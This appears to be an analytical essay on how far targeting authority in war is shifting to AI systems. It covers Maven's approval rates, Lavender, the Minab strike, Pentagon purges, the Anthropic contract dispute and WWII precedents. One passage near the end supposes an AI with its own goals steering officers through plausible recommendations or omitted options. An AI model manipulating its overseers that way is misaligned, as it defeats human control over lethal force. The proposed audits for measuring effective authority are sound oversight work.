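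The pilots had a reputation to defend, and the drones may sometimes have been the only aircraft available. The survey also recorded opinion at only one moment, just as the war against Islamic State was making drones much more common, and CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) predicted that troops would learn to trust them. People flew these drones, so neither side was really arguing about trust in a machine's judgment. But the troops who told researchers they preferred a pilot overhead belonged to a military that was constantly calling in drones.

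### Three minutes for each target

The surveys and experiments mostly gave people one decision at a time, but software can give them thousands. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir targeting software that combines data from many sensors and uses AI to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand.

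Maven, which has Claude built in, reportedly raised the number of targets processed each day from under 100 to 5,000. It isn't clear what counts as a processed target, or how many of the 5,000 would need an officer's approval. If all of them did, and a headquarters kept ten approvers on duty day and night, the approvers would have a combined 14,400 minutes a day, or just under three minutes per target.

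| Proposals a day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes 24 seconds |
| 5,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds |

These times don't account for meals, handovers or difficult cases. In under three minutes, an officer could check that the coordinates match the building in the picture and that it isn't on a no-strike list, but would hardly have time to ask an analyst why the building was on the target list or look for signs that its use had changed. At this pace, as CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns, human judgment risks becoming a matter of procedure.

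A military that wanted longer reviews could assign more people to them. Spending fifteen minutes on each of 5,000 proposals a day would take about 52 approvers on duty at all times, or at least 156 people working eight-hour shifts. A force with over a million members could spare that many, but it would lose some of the staff savings that made the software attractive, and it would need enough officers with the training to disagree with the software.

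The figures for actual strikes are much lower. Steckler reports that American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, an average of about 342 a day. At that rate, ten approvers on duty around the clock could spend 42 minutes on each target. So the strike figures alone don't show that anyone approved targets in a rush, although the pace was uneven and probably much higher in the opening days.

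If Maven really was processing up to 5,000 targets a day, there are several possible reasons why only a few hundred strikes followed. Officers may have rejected many targets, aircraft and bombs may have been short, or many entries may have been duplicates. The software may also have ranked the targets, with people looking only at the top of the list. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes this danger, in which the AI determines which options reach a commander before the commander weighs any of them. A commander who carefully rejects half the proposals still can't choose a target, or consider a reason for holding fire, that never appeared on the screen. Missing such an option is an error of omission, the form of automation bias that the West Point experiment could not test.

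The number of targets an AI proposes can influence a campaign even if every target is lawful and officers check each one. Shereshevsky points out that the law of armed conflict permits attacks on military targets without requiring them, and that armies have often held back because they couldn't find or strike everything. In his illustration, human analysts find a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI finds fifty a day. Officers keep receiving good targets and approving them, so the war becomes more destructive without anyone deciding that it should. He presents this as theory rather than an experimental finding. An army determined to destroy a city might also be able to do it without software.

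### Lavender and the school in Minab

The best-known claim that human approval has become a formality concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected militants in Gaza. The Israeli research team, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, cites reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

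The reports began with anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine in 2024. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting about reviews lasting seconds was probably wrong. They draw on a later Washington Post investigation to argue that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders would accept under their rules of engagement.

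Their correction matters for assigning blame, because it puts the responsibility on commanders instead of careless operators. But it gives less reassurance that people chose the targets. If a commander decides that anyone the software rates above a certain score is a legitimate target, the human judgment is in setting the score, and the software determines who is above it. That is close to standing authority, even if somebody also approves each name. An operator who signs quickly under this arrangement is following the commander's policy rather than showing bias.

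The deaths at the school in Minab, in southern Iran, are better established than their cause. Steckler reports that an air strike there killed over 175 children and teachers and is under formal investigation. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports about 120 children killed. The two figures may be consistent, since the higher one includes adults. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

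Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Nobody has publicly shown that software proposed the school as a target, or that an officer with more time would have spotted the mistake.

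If outdated intelligence was the cause, the case would still reveal a weakness in human approval. An officer who checks a recommendation against the same old database that produced it adds no new information by approving it. The reviewer needs a separate source, such as a recent photograph or somebody who knows the neighbourhood, and time to consult it. People make this kind of mistake without AI too, as the American strikes in Kunduz and Kabul showed, but the software gives them more chances to make it each day.

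### How to tell who is deciding

Rejection rates are the obvious evidence to ask for, but they are easy to misread. Let e be the share of the software's proposals that are wrong, and d the share of those wrong proposals that reviewers catch. If reviewers never reject a good target, then

rejection rate = e × d

A rejection rate of 1% could mean that 1% of proposals are wrong and reviewers catch them all, or that 10% are wrong and reviewers catch a tenth of them. The paperwork would look the same in both cases, but in the second, reviewers handling 5,000 proposals a day would approve 450 bad ones.

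Review times help a little in telling whether officers are using their own judgment. If officers spend 20 seconds on each target whatever the likely harm to civilians, they probably aren't judging much. Long reviews prove less, because an officer can spend half an hour reading material that the software selected. The logs would be more useful if they also showed whether the officer had opened any other source, and whether rejections became rarer late in a shift.

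Blind audits could measure d directly. An auditor would add proposals known to be wrong to the queue, such as a school listed as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers caught. Doing this in a live campaign would be reckless without a reliable way to stop the strike, but militaries could do it in exercises or with records of old cases. The audit should also include good targets and important warnings that the software left out, to see whether anyone looks for them.

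A small change to the audit would measure effective authority itself. Auditors would give similar officers the same evidence about the same target, but tell half of them that the software recommends a strike and the other half that it doesn't. The measure is

P(approve given the software recommends it) − P(approve given it does not)

If the result is close to 1, the software is deciding, and if it is close to 0, the officers are. The West Point experiment was a simple version of this test, with aircraft silhouettes and very low stakes. No military has published such a test of the people who approve real strikes, or the rejection rates and review times for a campaign like the one in Iran.

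Without that evidence, any judgment of how far authority has moved is partly guesswork. Software very probably greatly influences which targets American officers look at, since nobody could search that much data by hand, but it is unknown how often it determines whether a particular target is attacked. There is little sign that it has taken over the larger decisions about whom to fight, which kinds of target to attack and how much civilian harm to accept. Lindsay's argument that AI makes human judgment more valuable, which also appears in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, is plausible for those larger decisions, but it doesn't address the lack of time facing the officer with three minutes.

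Even with only 20 seconds to decide, almost anyone would reject a strike on their own headquarters. Quick approval is a much stronger check on absurd orders than on plausible mistakes, so an AI with its own goals would have to make recommendations that looked reasonable, or leave things out. That would limit what it could do, at least while officers can tell a reasonable plan from an absurd one. War on the Rocks describes a possible future in which commanders carry out an AI's brilliant but incomprehensible strategies. An officer who had seen several strange recommendations win battles would have good reason to approve the next one.

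## When political leaders override military reluctance

Political leaders control many of the people and rules behind the restraints described so far. A president can replace an officer who refuses to use an AI system, create a rival organisation that wants to use it, or drop a supplier whose contract forbids the use. The Trump administration has taken steps of all three kinds since 2025. The United States has been at war with Iran since February 2026, but that war has never threatened American survival. These steps therefore give some idea of what a determined government can do without the pressure of a major war.

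### Replacing people

In February 2025 President Trump fired General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, without explanation, as Al-Monitor (2026) recounts. Hegseth removed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, who led the Navy, and General Jim Slife, the Air Force's second-ranking officer, in the same round, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By about the start of September 2026, the Washington Post had counted more than two dozen top officers dismissed under Hegseth. The New York Times reported that he had also personally struck at least 45 officers from promotion lists that year. (Both figures appear in Axios' *Pentagon turmoil deepens as Hegseth consolidates control*.)

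The dismissal of military lawyers has the clearest connection to restraints on force. In February 2025 Hegseth announced he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and told reporters he didn't want them to be "roadblocks" to the President's orders. Their staffs advise commanders on attacks and review new weapons. Federal law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with their independent advice, but it doesn't protect their jobs. Hegseth's complaint was not about AI, but a lawyer who has to advise against an autonomous weapon now knows that Hegseth replaced lawyers he saw as obstacles.

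Other dismissals are weak evidence that political leaders remove officers for modernising too slowly. In April 2026, just over a month into the war with Iran, Hegseth made General Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, retire more than a year before his term was due to end, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. General David Hodne, who ran the Army's Transformation and Training Command, lost his post at the same time. George had championed a programme to get new drones to Army brigades quickly, and the third general removed that day ran the chaplains.

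The Pentagon gave no reason for George's removal, according to AP. The New York Times, as cited by The Daily Beast, reported that he was removed because he and the Army Secretary, Dan Driscoll, had refused to take two Black and two female officers off a list for promotion to one-star general, a dispute unrelated to weapons. Driscoll resigned months later after clashing with Hegseth over the Army's leadership and modernisation, but the reporting doesn't show that he wanted less AI than Hegseth did.

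Dismissals unrelated to AI can still affect decisions about it. James McPherson, a retired rear admiral, said in an interview carried by OPB that officers struck from promotion lists used to learn the cause and get a chance to respond. If nobody explains a dismissal, other officers can't tell which disagreements could get them dismissed. An officer with doubts about targeting software might keep quiet even though nobody has lost a job over such doubts. In The Hill's *Georgia Republican says ouster of Gen. George will have ‘chilling effect’* (2026), a Republican congressman warned of this kind of effect after George's removal.

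These firings have not stopped all senior officers from objecting. Well after most of them, the head of the Navy and three regional commanders put on record their objections to longer deployments for the Iran war, according to the Post's reporting in Axios. A Pentagon spokesman called such objections "standard". These officers had strong evidence, since the head of the Navy could say that barely a quarter of the destroyers were ready to deploy. An officer who distrusts an AI system will often lack such definite evidence, especially after the cuts to testing.

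A government that replaces a reluctant general has to choose a successor from the same profession. If most senior officers believe that a person should decide whom to kill, the successor probably believes it too. A president could keep going down the ranks until someone agreed to let AI decide, but would lose experienced commanders along the way.

### Building a rival organisation

Creating a new organisation avoids some of these difficulties, because its members don't have an old way of fighting to defend. The American services normally recruit, train, equip and promote people, while combatant commands direct them in operations. A service that dislikes a weapon can therefore deny it money and talented people even when a combatant commander wants it. When Congress thought in the 1980s that the services were similarly neglecting their elite units, it created Special Operations Command and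 gave it its own budget.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed something comparable for drones, a four-star Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, congressional officials said that the lessons of Replicator and the drone forces set up by Ukraine in 2024 and Russia in 2025 had influenced the idea. The committee chose a combatant command over a separate service after what one official called a "very spirited" debate. The magazine reports that the bill would allow but not require the Pentagon to create the command, although the Arms Control Association describes the provision as a mandate.

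Hegseth announced his own version on 30 September, under the name Autonomous Warfare Command. It would have "service-like authorities", as Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported, and would combine buying drones with using them. To prepare for it, he set up Project Agincourt, named after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen helped beat a larger French army. (France won the war.)

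He put two unusual people in charge of the project. Owen West is a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, the office that brings commercial technology into the military. Max Strasiser is an enlisted Navy SEAL who had led the development of unmanned systems for an elite naval unit. Both report directly to Hegseth, an arrangement that resembles the one Posen describes, in which civilian leaders work through mavericks.

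| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | Senate committee publishes its proposal |
| 30 September 2026 | Hegseth announces the command and Project Agincourt |
| 14 October 2026 | Hegseth and the service secretaries discuss the plan in public |
| 30 November 2026 | West and Strasiser set deadlines in a memo |
| 4 December 2026 | Deadline for telling the services to create robotics career fields |
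| 31 December 2026 | Deadline for consulting Congress on buying and other service-like powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Deadline for sending the President a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Target for beginning operations |

A new combatant command needs authorisation in law, according to Vincent, and Congress has not provided it. Under the memo's fallback, the Secretary would delegate powers he already has. That could probably produce a headquarters with staff and drones, but it could not give the command its own permanent budget.

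The services have accepted the plan in public. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will set up a component command. The services' civilian heads are political appointees who had little choice but to support the plan, so their support is weak evidence of what their pilots and tank officers think. The components would give the services a quieter way to resist. A service could send its weaker officers to its component, as the Air Force was said to have done with its early drone squadrons, or be slow to spend money, as the Air Force was when Gates wanted pilots to control several aircraft at once.

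The career fields may matter more than the headquarters. A captain who specialises in drones can now expect to compete for promotion against pilots and infantry officers, before boards made up largely of the same groups. In a dedicated field, the captain would compete against other drone specialists for posts that only they could fill, and there would be a four-star job at the top. Ambitious officers would have a reason to join, and those who rose would have a reason to ask Congress for more drones. This is close to what Rosen thought lasting change required, though his theory also implies a long wait. A lieutenant who joins in 2027 is unlikely to become a general before the late 2040s, so the first leaders will have to come from older specialities.

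None of this gives an AI authority to fire. The command could fly a hundred thousand drones, each with a human pilot, and Directive 3000.09 would still apply to any other drones that selected their own targets. Under the Senate's version, the command would develop doctrine and prepare forces, but their "operational employment" would be through other combatant commands. Officers of the Pacific command, for example, would still decide what to attack in the Pacific.

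The new careers could even create opponents of autonomy. A corps of expert drone pilots might defend its skills as stubbornly as fighter pilots have defended theirs. But keeping a thousand drones in the air at once takes a thousand pilots if each drone needs its own, and only fifty people if each can supervise twenty drones. Hegseth wants drones at scale, and a command that has to deliver them will feel pressure to have each person supervise more drones every time it plans an operation.

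### Removing a supplier's limits

Companies can also restrict what a military does with their AI. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the clause can't forbid anything the law permits. The law of armed conflict still applies, as does the directive while it remains in force. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, and a supplier's own terms could preserve a limit that the Pentagon had dropped.

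The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed account of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over restrictions on the use of Anthropic's Claude models. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to lift the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

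Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also thought AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

The Pentagon's main objection was to a private company having any say over operations. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the company's leaders had suggested that the military call them in real time to request exceptions. He also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude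 for either prohibited purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were arguing about who should decide, not about a particular autonomous weapon.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. It refused, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. The Pentagon had six months to replace Claude.

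Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions in cases under different laws. On 27 August the court in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. The judge found it undisputed that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse legitimate national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

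On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former officials backed the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably take the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

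Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. In May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for AI in classified settings. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. One supplier's refusal can therefore delay a government by some months and deprive it of a good product. To do much more, most of the leading suppliers would have to refuse together.

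Anthropic's limits were also narrower than the publicity suggested. As far as the court record shows, they didn't prevent Claude from recommending targets for a person to approve, which is the use most likely to shift effective authority to software. The company had no technical way to enforce the limits and couldn't see how the military was using its model.

The case also gives reason to doubt that distrust of AI will hold governments back. In his memo, Michael called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned of hidden biases and backdoors. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon had therefore cited a serious danger in the technology as a reason to remove one company, while continuing to buy similar models from that company's competitors.

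### Officers' warnings and Congress's proposals

Some serving commanders have defended human control in public. At a conference in Tampa on 19 May 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, said, "There will always be a human in the loop of that delivery of violence." He compared AI weapons to the first stone thrown from a sling, whose thrower needed confidence about where it would land (White and Schogol, 2026, *AI in special operations will always have 'a human in the loop'*). He also said troops had to be "very careful" about using AI to deliver lethal force. The Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026) quoted that remark alongside Hegseth's description of his policy as "AI-first with everything we do".

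Bradley said this less than two months after George's removal, so the dismissals had not silenced senior officers on the subject. But he isn't resisting AI in general, and in April he told lawmakers that his command was adding AI and autonomy "at every level", according to Nextgov's *SOCOM adding AI, autonomy ‘at every level,’ commander says* (2026). He was answering a question about using AI to find targets, and his condition was that a human decides to use lethal force. An officer could formally meet that condition by approving every target the software found.

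Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said in June that a human must remain the "final decider" and that Congress should put this into law rather than rely on commanders' promises alone. He admitted that, after 36 years in uniform, he understood the instinct to tell lawmakers to leave the military alone.

The Senate committee has moved in that direction with its rules on human judgment. One of them, based on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, requires that people keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) quotes a professor who attributes the measure to fear that an autonomous system could kill civilians with no clear human decision-maker. Kelly and Republican Tom Cotton also want the Pentagon to study whether AI is eroding essential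 fighting skills. Such erosion would affect officers' ability to tell when a machine is wrong.

A House proposal would have the Pentagon set policy for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force, including software that develops targets. The Senate's supervision rules and Directive 3000.09 both leave out most such systems. The House bill would also create a system for reporting AI incidents. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this was partly a push to make the Pentagon report things it doesn't want overseen.

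Congress is trying to supervise military AI much more than to stop it. The Senate text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the House version leaves most of the details to the department. Still, support for human control is broader than support for Anthropic. Republicans on the Senate committee accepted rules drafted largely by Democrats while their own party's President was demanding less bureaucracy.

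### What an order can remove

| Restraint | Can the President or Secretary remove it by order? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| An officer or lawyer who objects | Yes, within a day | A successor who may share the objection |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Yes, by a waiver or a new directive | Laws on testing, and the law of armed conflict |
| A supplier's terms | Yes, within months, by switching supplier | Courts can limit how the government punishes the company |
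| Promotion rules that favour older specialities | Partly, within a year or two | What officers admire |
| Commanders' criminal liability | Partly, by pardons | Foreign and international courts |
| Acts of Congress | No | Officials can still enforce them weakly |
| Doubts about whether the AI works | No | Only better AI, or misleading evidence, would remove them |

In 2019 Trump pardoned two Army officers over killings in Afghanistan, one already convicted and the other awaiting trial. A commander who expected similar treatment would have less reason to fear prosecution for releasing a weapon that was reckless to use. Few officers would want to rely on a pardon, though, since the next president might not grant one.

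Political leaders can order the navy to install an AI system on a ship, but they can't make the captain trust it. In a fleet or an army, thousands of people can decline to use equipment they are given, as Apache squadrons did when they left their Shadow drones at home. A headquarters is easier to change, because a general appointed for liking the software, with a few dozen staff who agree, could begin using it to choose targets for a whole region. Political pressure is therefore likely to work fastest on authority at headquarters, which is the kind that matters most for AI risk.

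Orders are also easy to reverse. A new president could restore the senior review in an afternoon, but would find it much harder to close a four-star command with its own schools and contractors, and several thousand people whose careers depend on it.

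## Whether the restraints hold in war

The last premise of the sceptical argument is that militaries would keep withholding broad standing authority from AI even in an emergency. No country has yet fought for its survival while owning an AI that could run a campaign, so the evidence has to come from older weapons and from Ukraine, and it is mixed. In the Second World War, the United States abandoned a treaty restraint on its submarines in an afternoon, while armies with large stocks of poison gas mostly left them in storage.

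### Submarines after Pearl Harbor

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 held submarines to the same rules as surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first getting the passengers and crew to safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted. Obeying was dangerous because the submarine had to surface, and difficult because it had little room for prisoners. But Americans had taken the principle seriously, going to war with Germany in 1917 partly because German submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning.

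On 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the head of the US Navy, Admiral Harold Stark, ordered: "Execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare." Morgan (2016), in a review of *Execute Against Japan*, gives the time as 5.52 p.m. in Washington. Captains could now sink any Japanese ship on sight. Stark was giving authority to people rather than machines, but his order resembled the grants of authority that matter for AI risk in that it approved a class of targets in advance, across an entire ocean, with no end date.

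Stark could act so fast because the Navy had prepared. According to Wisecup (2010), another review of *Execute Against Japan*, an admiral had recommended the policy in a memorandum in March 1941. The Navy's General Board rejected the idea, but Stark kept the memorandum. Stark knew the State Department would never agree, so he didn't ask. Instead, he privately told his commander in the Philippines what to expect. There appears to be no record of civilian leaders taking part in the decision.

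The case is evidence against treating peacetime rules as a guide to wartime conduct. On the morning of the attack, a treaty was in place, a Navy rulebook repeated it, and captains had learned that other navies might hunt them down as pirates if they broke it.

*Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009) describes how quickly those captains adjusted. One recalled that the order had cheered him. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried written authorisation, so somebody was still worried about the law, but the Navy later stopped issuing such letters. It never changed the rule itself, and the rulebook it reissued in April 1944, after more than two years of unrestricted warfare, still required captains to obey the treaty.

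The Navy also did not explain where the new authority ended. Slade Cutter, one of its best captains, sank three fishing boats in three days, with no survivors, and was disgusted. He asked Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, what to do about such boats. Lockwood told him to let his conscience be his guide, and Cutter left them alone from then on. In January 1943, Dudley Morton, perhaps the most admired captain in the force, ordered his crew to fire on the survivors of a troopship and their lifeboats. He reasoned that any soldier who got ashore might kill an American. Many of the men in the water were Indian prisoners of war. Morton's superiors never censured him.

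An AI given authority as hastily would also need limits that nobody had written down. Cutter's limits came from his conscience, and a military cannot count on an AI having one.

After the war, the Allies tried Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had led Germany's submarines. The Nuremberg tribunal held that the old rule was still law and that Dönitz had broken it by having neutral ships sunk without warning inside declared zones and by ordering crews not to rescue survivors. It sentenced him to ten years in prison for other crimes but declined to base the sentence on these breaches. The judges cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and a statement from Admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had fought the same way in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

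The tribunal upheld the rule but imposed no penalty for breaking it, because both sides had done so. That weakens commanders' liability as a wartime restraint on AI. An officer who gave a machine unlawfully wide authority could reasonably expect leniency if the enemy had done the same, and in a long war between great powers the enemy probably would have.

### A torpedo that found its own target

The US Navy also quickly gave a machine some authority during that war. The Mark 24, a torpedo that aircraft dropped near submerged submarines, had underwater microphones on its left, right, top and bottom, and steered towards whichever side was louder. Once in the water, it steered without human approval. The Naval Submarine League's *Part Four*, from a history of American torpedoes, dates the first planning meeting to 10 December 1941 and the first sinking to 14 May 1943, seventeen months later.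 The Mark 24 eventually sank 37 submarines.

A civilian science agency ran the work and had teams at Harvard and Bell Laboratories compete while sharing their results, which by one estimate saved a year. The speed did not come from skipping tests, since Bell's team alone made 192 test runs in the water in about six months. Over almost the same period, submariners in the Pacific were struggling with an ordinary torpedo, the Mark 14. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had never tried the torpedo's secret new exploder on a live target, partly to save money, and blamed the crews' aim when it failed. The submariners could not rely on their torpedoes until October 1943.

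The Mark 24 turned back if it rose above a depth of about 40 feet, to keep it away from ships on the surface, and Allied aircraft did not drop it when working with friendly surface forces. Even so, one chased a British ship, HMS Biter.

This is only weak evidence that war overcomes resistance to machines, because there was little resistance in the first place. No treaty prohibited the weapon, and nobody's career depended on guiding torpedoes by hand. The Mark 24 is better evidence that a navy rushing to field a weapon can still restrict its authority to certain depths and places, at least when the weapon is simple and the danger to the navy's own ships is obvious.

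### Gas and nuclear weapons

Gas caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use. The United States and Japan had not ratified the Protocol when the next war began, and all the main powers built up stocks. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked. Yet the major armies generally did not use gas on each other. (Germany used it to murder people in extermination camps, and Japan used it in battle against China, which could not reply in kind.)

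Leaders came close to changing their minds. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military advisers for a cold calculation of whether to use gas on Germany, and they advised against it. In May 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, raised the possibility of using gas against Japanese troops holding out in caves and bunkers. By then Japan could have done little in return, so fear of retaliation cannot fully explain American restraint.

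Political control of nuclear weapons has held for longer. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his express permission, and no country has used one in war since. But the control had exceptions. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower gave certain commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and they could not reach him in time. Lyndon Johnson's administration kept a version of this arrangement. American missile submarines also lacked for decades the electronic locks that the United States put on many other nuclear weapons, largely because a crew might be out of contact when it most needed to fire. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine that had lost touch with Moscow reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo.

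Eisenhower gave his generals standing authority over nuclear weapons, the most closely guarded weapons in the world, because he feared that the enemy might kill him or cut his communications, not because he trusted their judgment more than his own. The same fear is one of the main reasons given for letting drones choose targets.

### Why some restraints gave way

The Navy badly wanted to attack Japan's shipping, and the submarine rule stood in the way. Japan depended on that shipping for oil and food, and at the start of the war submarines were the only American naval weapon that could reach it across the Pacific. Gas offered much less military advantage because it slowed an attacker's own advance, the wind could blow it back, and well-trained troops had masks.

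The threat of retaliation was also weaker in submarine warfare. A country that used gas or a nuclear weapon could expect the same in return on its own cities. The US Navy had much less to fear from Japanese submarines, which concentrated on warships.

Leaders could also keep gas shells and atomic bombs in guarded depots and release them by a separate decision. The submarine crews were already at sea with torpedoes aboard, and only the list of permitted targets changed. It is also easy to tell whether an army has used gas at all, so both sides can recognise "none" as a limit.

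Jeffrey Legro, a political scientist who compared submarine warfare, bombing and gas in a 1995 book, put more weight on military culture. He argued that armed forces tended to break rules that interfered with how they preferred to fight, and to keep rules against methods they had never planned to use. The American submariners fit this account only partly. Some planners had wanted unrestricted warfare, but the captains had trained to attack warships, yet began sinking freighters at once.

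On nearly all these points, military AI looks more like the submarine. It is useful, it is already spread across thousands of drones and headquarters, and commanders can widen its authority by changing a setting or a list. No obvious line separates some authority from none. Retaliation also does not deter in the same way, because an enemy that lets its machines choose targets gives its opponent a reason to do the same. The exception is AI with authority over nuclear weapons or over strikes that might provoke their use, where leaders have the same reasons for caution they had in 1945.

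### Permission changes faster than skill

In *Winning the Next War*, Rosen studied three wartime attempts to innovate: the British tank in the First World War, and the American submarine force and strategic bombers in the Second. He argued that such attempts are harder than they look because a service has to redefine success, learn how to measure it, and build the intelligence and routines to act on it, all while fighting. The results often come too late to affect much of the war. The British first used tanks in September 1916, almost two years after the trenches had formed, and were still working out how to use them in large numbers more than a year later.

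The American submarine force shows that a military can have permission to attack long before it has the skill to do so well. Captains were allowed to attack any Japanese ship from the first day of the war, but in all of 1942 they sank only 180, about as many as German submarines sank in two months of that year. Their torpedoes were bad, their tactics were wrong, and the Navy had to replace captains who were too timid. In 1944, with these problems largely fixed, they sank 603.

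Rosen's finding gives sceptics limited comfort, because it is about using a new method effectively, and a military can grant authority to a system that it uses badly. A military that had never planned or trained for AI-run operations would probably take years to do them well, and the war might end first. But the dangerous period might be the first year, when commanders have already widened an AI's authority and nobody has learned what to measure or which failures to look for.

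### Ukraine: fast approvals and many pilots

Colonel Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian officer, argues in Small Wars Journal that the speed limits Rosen described were those of industrial-era armies and no longer apply. Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch in February 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion. Small units and volunteers had developed most of the methods, and the government then paid for the ones that succeeded. Software that combines satellite images, drone video and soldiers' reports has cut the time from spotting a target to hitting it, often to minutes.

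The approval rules changed just as much. According to Steckler, Ukraine took an average of one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system before 2022, and can now do it in as little as two weeks. A later reform lets the military buy unmanned systems based on the manufacturer's own quality certificate, with no further state oversight, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*. sk.ua's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* (2026) dates the government's decision to 2 March.

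| Period | Drone models approved | All weapons and equipment approved |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Over 550 | Over 1,300, counting only Ukrainian-made models |
| January to August 2026 | 565, all Ukrainian-made | 1,526, about 91% of them Ukrainian-made |

Ukraine approved about as many types of drone in eight months of 2026 as in all of 2025. The 2025 figures come from RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine approves more than 500 drone models for service in a year* (2026), and the 2026 figures come from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare* (2026).

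Ukraine, fighting for survival, dropped most of its buying and testing restraints, but most of its attack drones still depended on a person to find and pick the target. This suggests that those restraints were not what kept machines from choosing targets. Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and kept recruiting. The most common form of autonomy was terminal guidance, in which the pilot selects a target and the drone finishes the attack if jamming cuts the link.

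The reasons on record for training the 50,000 pilots are mostly technical, so their number doesn't prove that soldiers won't give up control even in desperate circumstances. Steckler says that Ukraine kept training pilots because people still outperformed the available systems. In September 2026, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, a Ukrainian news agency's report on how AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming, still concluded that AI could not fully replace the operator.

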